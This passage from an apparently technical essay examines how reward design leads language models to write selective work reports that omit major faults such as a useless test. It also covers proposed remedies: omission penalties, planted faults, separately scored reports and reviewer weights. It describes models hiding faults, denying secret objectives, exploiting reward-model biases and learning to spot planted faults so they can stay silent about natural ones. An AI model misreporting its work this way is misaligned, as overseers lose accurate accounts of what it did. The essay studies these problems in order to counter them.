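Penalizing selective reports makes them as rare as they were before training, but mostly by producing reports that admit nothing. Only about 6% of reports would mention the useless test, down from 20% before training. Penalizing any report that omits the useless test brings the share back to 20%. Selective reports are still common, but whether a report mentions the variable name no longer helps predict whether it omits the useless test.

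This correction can handle a bias that depends on severity, because the developer can define the pattern to be penalized as leaving out a major fault. Retraining on edited pairs could also handle it if the reward model is given the files, but removing a single direction probably can't. Shapira and colleagues stress, however, that their penalty needs a reliable detector for the pattern, and detecting an omission requires knowing about the fault.

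### Finding more faults

Better checking by the grader changes the incentive even without a penalty for omissions. In the flagging model, if the grader's chance of finding the useless test rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the advantage of admitting it changes from −0.2 to +0.2. At the optimum, the language model would then admit it in 65% of reports instead of 3.3%.

To check the refund test, the developer can delete the body of the new function and run the test again. If the test still passes, it doesn't check the function.

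Finding other faults takes judgment, and judging more than once helps. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a system that accepts a mathematical proof only if all eight of its independent checks accept it, since some checks may miss the critical flaw. If one check finds a fault 40% of the time, two independent checks find it 64% of the time, which is enough for admission to earn more reward than omission in the refund example. Checks by copies of the same model are not fully independent, so the real gain would be smaller. More checks also produce more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 5% of sound work, eight independent checks will together flag about a third of it.

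Asking a grader narrow questions may work better than asking general ones. In *QED* (2026), a system for writing proofs, a single checker responsible for everything repeatedly missed critical problems because it had to attend to too many things at once. A grader asked only whether the test runs the new function might do better than one asked to review the whole submission.

### Penalties for hiding planted faults

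Developers who plant a fault don't need a grader to find it. They can, for example, add a useless test to the model's work and penalize any report that doesn't mention it. If the model can't tell planted faults from natural ones, the penalty should teach it to report both.

The penalty has to be large when planted faults are rare. Suppose every training example contains one major fault, developers planted it in 5% of them, and admitting the fault otherwise has a disadvantage of 0.2. An omission then has a 5% chance of incurring the penalty $P$, so admission pays only if

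$$0.05\,P > 0.2, \quad \text{or} \quad P > 4.$$

That is twice the reward lost for the useless test itself. A penalty of exactly 4 only cancels the disadvantage, so the model still flags the test just 20% of the time. Raising that rate to 65% would require a penalty of 8.

The necessary penalty depends on what fraction of major faults are planted, not on how many examples contain a major fault. If only 20% of examples had a major fault, including the 5% with a planted one, a quarter of the major faults would be planted and a penalty above 0.8 would be enough.

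The penalty needed rises quickly if the model learns to recognize planted faults. A model that recognized three quarters of them could admit those and stay silent about all other faults. Only about 1.3% of the faults that looked natural to it would then carry a penalty, so the penalty would have to exceed 15 to discourage silence. If the model recognized every planted fault, no penalty would affect whether it admitted natural ones, and the developer would see perfect disclosure in training.

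Liu and colleagues ran into the problem of rare penalties when they trained a model with their stronger penalty for citing unretrieved passages. The violation occurred in only 18 of 58,368 recorded training attempts. Some measures of citation quality improved, but the trained model didn't commit the violation less often by itself. If the chance of a penalty in the refund example were that low, the penalty would have to exceed about 650. A penalty that large and rare would probably make training erratic, so planting more faults is better than raising the penalty.

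Habits learned on planted faults may also fail to carry over to the model's own mistakes, though in one study, training a model to admit wrong answers did carry over to a different kind of admission. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer was right. They then gave both the original and trained models longer tasks with a secret objective and told them to keep it confidential. When asked directly, the original model always denied having a secret objective, while the trained model almost always admitted it.

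Most of this effect disappeared when Li and colleagues supplied the wrong answers and trained the model only on the admissions. The model became much less likely to admit that it had a secret objective on two of the four tasks, and it no longer revealed the details on any of them. Telling the model to give wrong answers, which made the mistakes more like its own, restored part of the effect. The experiment used imitation training on very different tasks, but it suggests that developers should not rely entirely on inserted faults and could also train on mistakes the model makes itself.

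### Scoring the report separately from the work

Admitting a fault costs reward because the same score covers the work and the report. A developer could give the files to one grader, who never sees the report, and have another grader score only the report's accuracy. The useless test would then lower the score for the work by the same average amount whether or not the report mentioned it. In the flagging model, the cost cancels and the advantage of admission is simply

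$$\Delta = g$$

for faults of any size. With $g = 0.2$, the model would flag both faults 65% of the time. If the report's grader gave more credit for admitting more serious faults, the model would flag the useless test more often than the variable name.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used a version of this for mathematical proofs. Their model wrote a proof, then analyzed it and gave it a score of 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors or 0 for a fatal flaw. A trained verifier's score for the proof made up 76% of the reward. The other 24% depended on how closely the model's own score matched the verifier's, multiplied by a rating of the analysis.

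The table shows the reward for a fatally flawed proof, assuming that the analysis always gets the highest rating and that the proof gets full marks if the verifier misses the flaw.

| Model's own assessment | Verifier finds the flaw | Verifier misses the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Complete proof | 0 | 1.00 |
| Only minor errors | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Fatal flaw | 0.24 | 0.76 |

Full admission earns the highest average reward if the verifier finds the flaw more than half the time, and claiming a complete proof earns the highest if it finds the flaw less often than that. Admitting only minor errors always falls between the two, so this reward gives the model no reason to prefer it.

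Before this training, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. Afterward, on problems it had not fully solved, it typically identified the real problems in its proofs. This is encouraging, but Shao and colleagues asked the model to analyze its proof every time, so the result doesn't show which flaws it would mention without being asked. They also didn't report minor and fatal flaws separately.

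Ensuring that admitting a fault doesn't lower the reward may not be enough if admitting it doesn't raise the reward either. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), Feng, Goodman and colleagues started with a small model that had learned to say when it had failed to solve an arithmetic puzzle. They then trained it 20 times with rewards only for solving puzzles. The share of puzzles solved stayed between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures the model admitted ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%. The formula for training with a penalty for leaving the reference policy implies that a behavior stays the same if it doesn't affect the score. These runs had no such penalty, and the admission rate drifted.

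Feng and colleagues found a similar drift in how often a model used the phrase "Thanks for the question." When nothing in the prompt determined whether the model should use the phrase, its frequency ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use it, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. A clear rule about which faults a report must mention might therefore produce more consistent results than a grader with no preference.

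Penalizing departures from the reference policy on failed attempts could also make admissions more consistent, although the small models solved fewer puzzles with this penalty. If the reference policy is already selective, the penalty would preserve that selectivity.

Even when the report is scored separately, the score for the attempt can still affect it during training. When a puzzle attempt fails, training normally makes every word of the output less likely, including the words that admit the failure. Feng and colleagues found that this worked against admissions in all 517 groups of outputs where it could matter. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, they stopped the penalty for the failed attempt from applying to the report, and the rate of admission rose by 19 percentage points on average. Developers who use separate scores should therefore apply each one only to the words it concerns.

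### Faults that no grader finds

A grader that can't find a major fault can't tell an honest report from one that leaves the fault out. Separate scoring can then even penalize honesty. In the table for flawed proofs, a model that admits a fatal flaw the verifier missed gets 0.76, while one that claims a complete proof gets 1.

Confirming a fault is easier than finding it, as Shao and colleagues note about flaws in proofs. A grader that overlooked the useless test could open the file after reading the admission and confirm it. The developer could then reward the admission without lowering the score for the work. But if admitting a useless test earns more than saying nothing, a model could gain by writing a useless test and confessing. To prevent this, a sound test with a clean report would have to earn at least as much as the confession. The grader can't tell a sound test from a useless one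 that the model doesn't mention, so both would earn the same, and admission would lose its advantage. For faults that graders never find by themselves, no bonus can make admission earn more than silence without also rewarding models for creating faults to confess.

The model may be able to identify faults that its graders miss. A developer could ask it about the work in a separate conversation and penalize reports that omit faults it names there. However, the model could avoid the penalty by denying the fault in both conversations, which would make direct questions less useful for testing.

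In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of extra weights to act as a reviewer. These weights stay off while the model answers, then switch on to review the answer using the model's internal activity. They tested this on the public copy of Anthropic's model that exploits invented biases of reward models. Without the reviewer, the model never admitted this when questioned. The reviewer caught 96.6% of the answers that exploited a bias and cleared 95.3% of the others. An ordinary version of the same model, which saw only the answers, caught 46.1%.

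These figures come from a test in which half the answers exploited a bias. If only 5% of reports hid a major fault, nearly half of the reviewer's warnings would be false at the same accuracy. Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported the best of several review instructions. The reviewer sometimes described the exploit correctly but called it legitimate and approved the answer.

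The reviewer is weaker when the model may not know that anything is wrong. It did very poorly on invented statistics unless Dietz and colleagues trained it on them, perhaps because a model can make up a figure without representing it as false. The reviewer could likewise miss a useless test that the model never recognized as useless.

Because the extra weights are off while the model answers, training the reviewer can't change those answers. This no longer holds if a developer uses the reviewer's verdicts as rewards, since the model could then learn to write reports that the reviewer passes. Showing the verdicts to users or using them to choose work for closer inspection is safer. Users would then learn about more hidden faults even if the model's reports stayed selective.

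### Side effects

Rewarding admissions can lead the model to make many trivial ones. If each admission earned 0.2 regardless of severity, ten remarks about naming would earn 2, which equals the penalty for a useless test that the grader finds. Weighting the credit by severity removes most of this incentive. A small deduction for each remark would remove more of it, but the deduction would have to stay smaller than the credit for faults worth mentioning.

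Heavy penalties for omissions encourage false confessions. Suppose the penalty is 4 for leaving out a real major fault and 0.2 for reporting one that doesn't exist. A model that minimizes its expected penalty would report a major fault whenever it estimated the chance of one at above about 5%. Users would then get many warnings about sound tests and might start to ignore them. Training therefore needs plenty of examples of sound work and a penalty for false reports that is large enough to discourage them.

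Shao and colleagues faced a related problem with their verifier, which could earn full reward by scoring a flawed proof correctly while inventing the flaws. They trained another model to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed just as accurate. A similar check could confirm each fault in a coding report before the report earns any credit.

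It also matters whether the model believes what it admits. Li and colleagues trained a model to call its usual answers false on hard questions that it consistently got wrong. Most of the wider gain in honesty disappeared, but much of it returned when the admissions matched the model's beliefs, even though those beliefs were wrong. In the main experiment, the trained model confessed to an objective it didn't have only 0–1% of the time. Developers should therefore penalize the model for omitting faults it recognizes, and address the faults it doesn't recognize by teaching it to check its work.

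Penalties could also remove small admissions that users need. An inconsistent name is worth mentioning to the next person who edits the file, and a note that a function handles only one currency might save someone an hour. If a developer penalizes minor remarks as a sign of concealment, the model would stop making these useful ones too. The developer could check for this by comparing reports on work with no large faults before and after the change.

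The hardest side effect to notice is a model learning to tell planted faults from natural ones, because every score based on planted faults then improves while natural faults stay hidden. Developers can vary how they plant faults and include mistakes that the model made itself. They also need to keep a sample of finished work out of training and have engineers look for natural faults in it without reading the model's report. The share of those faults that the report mentions shows whether the new reward has changed what users find out.
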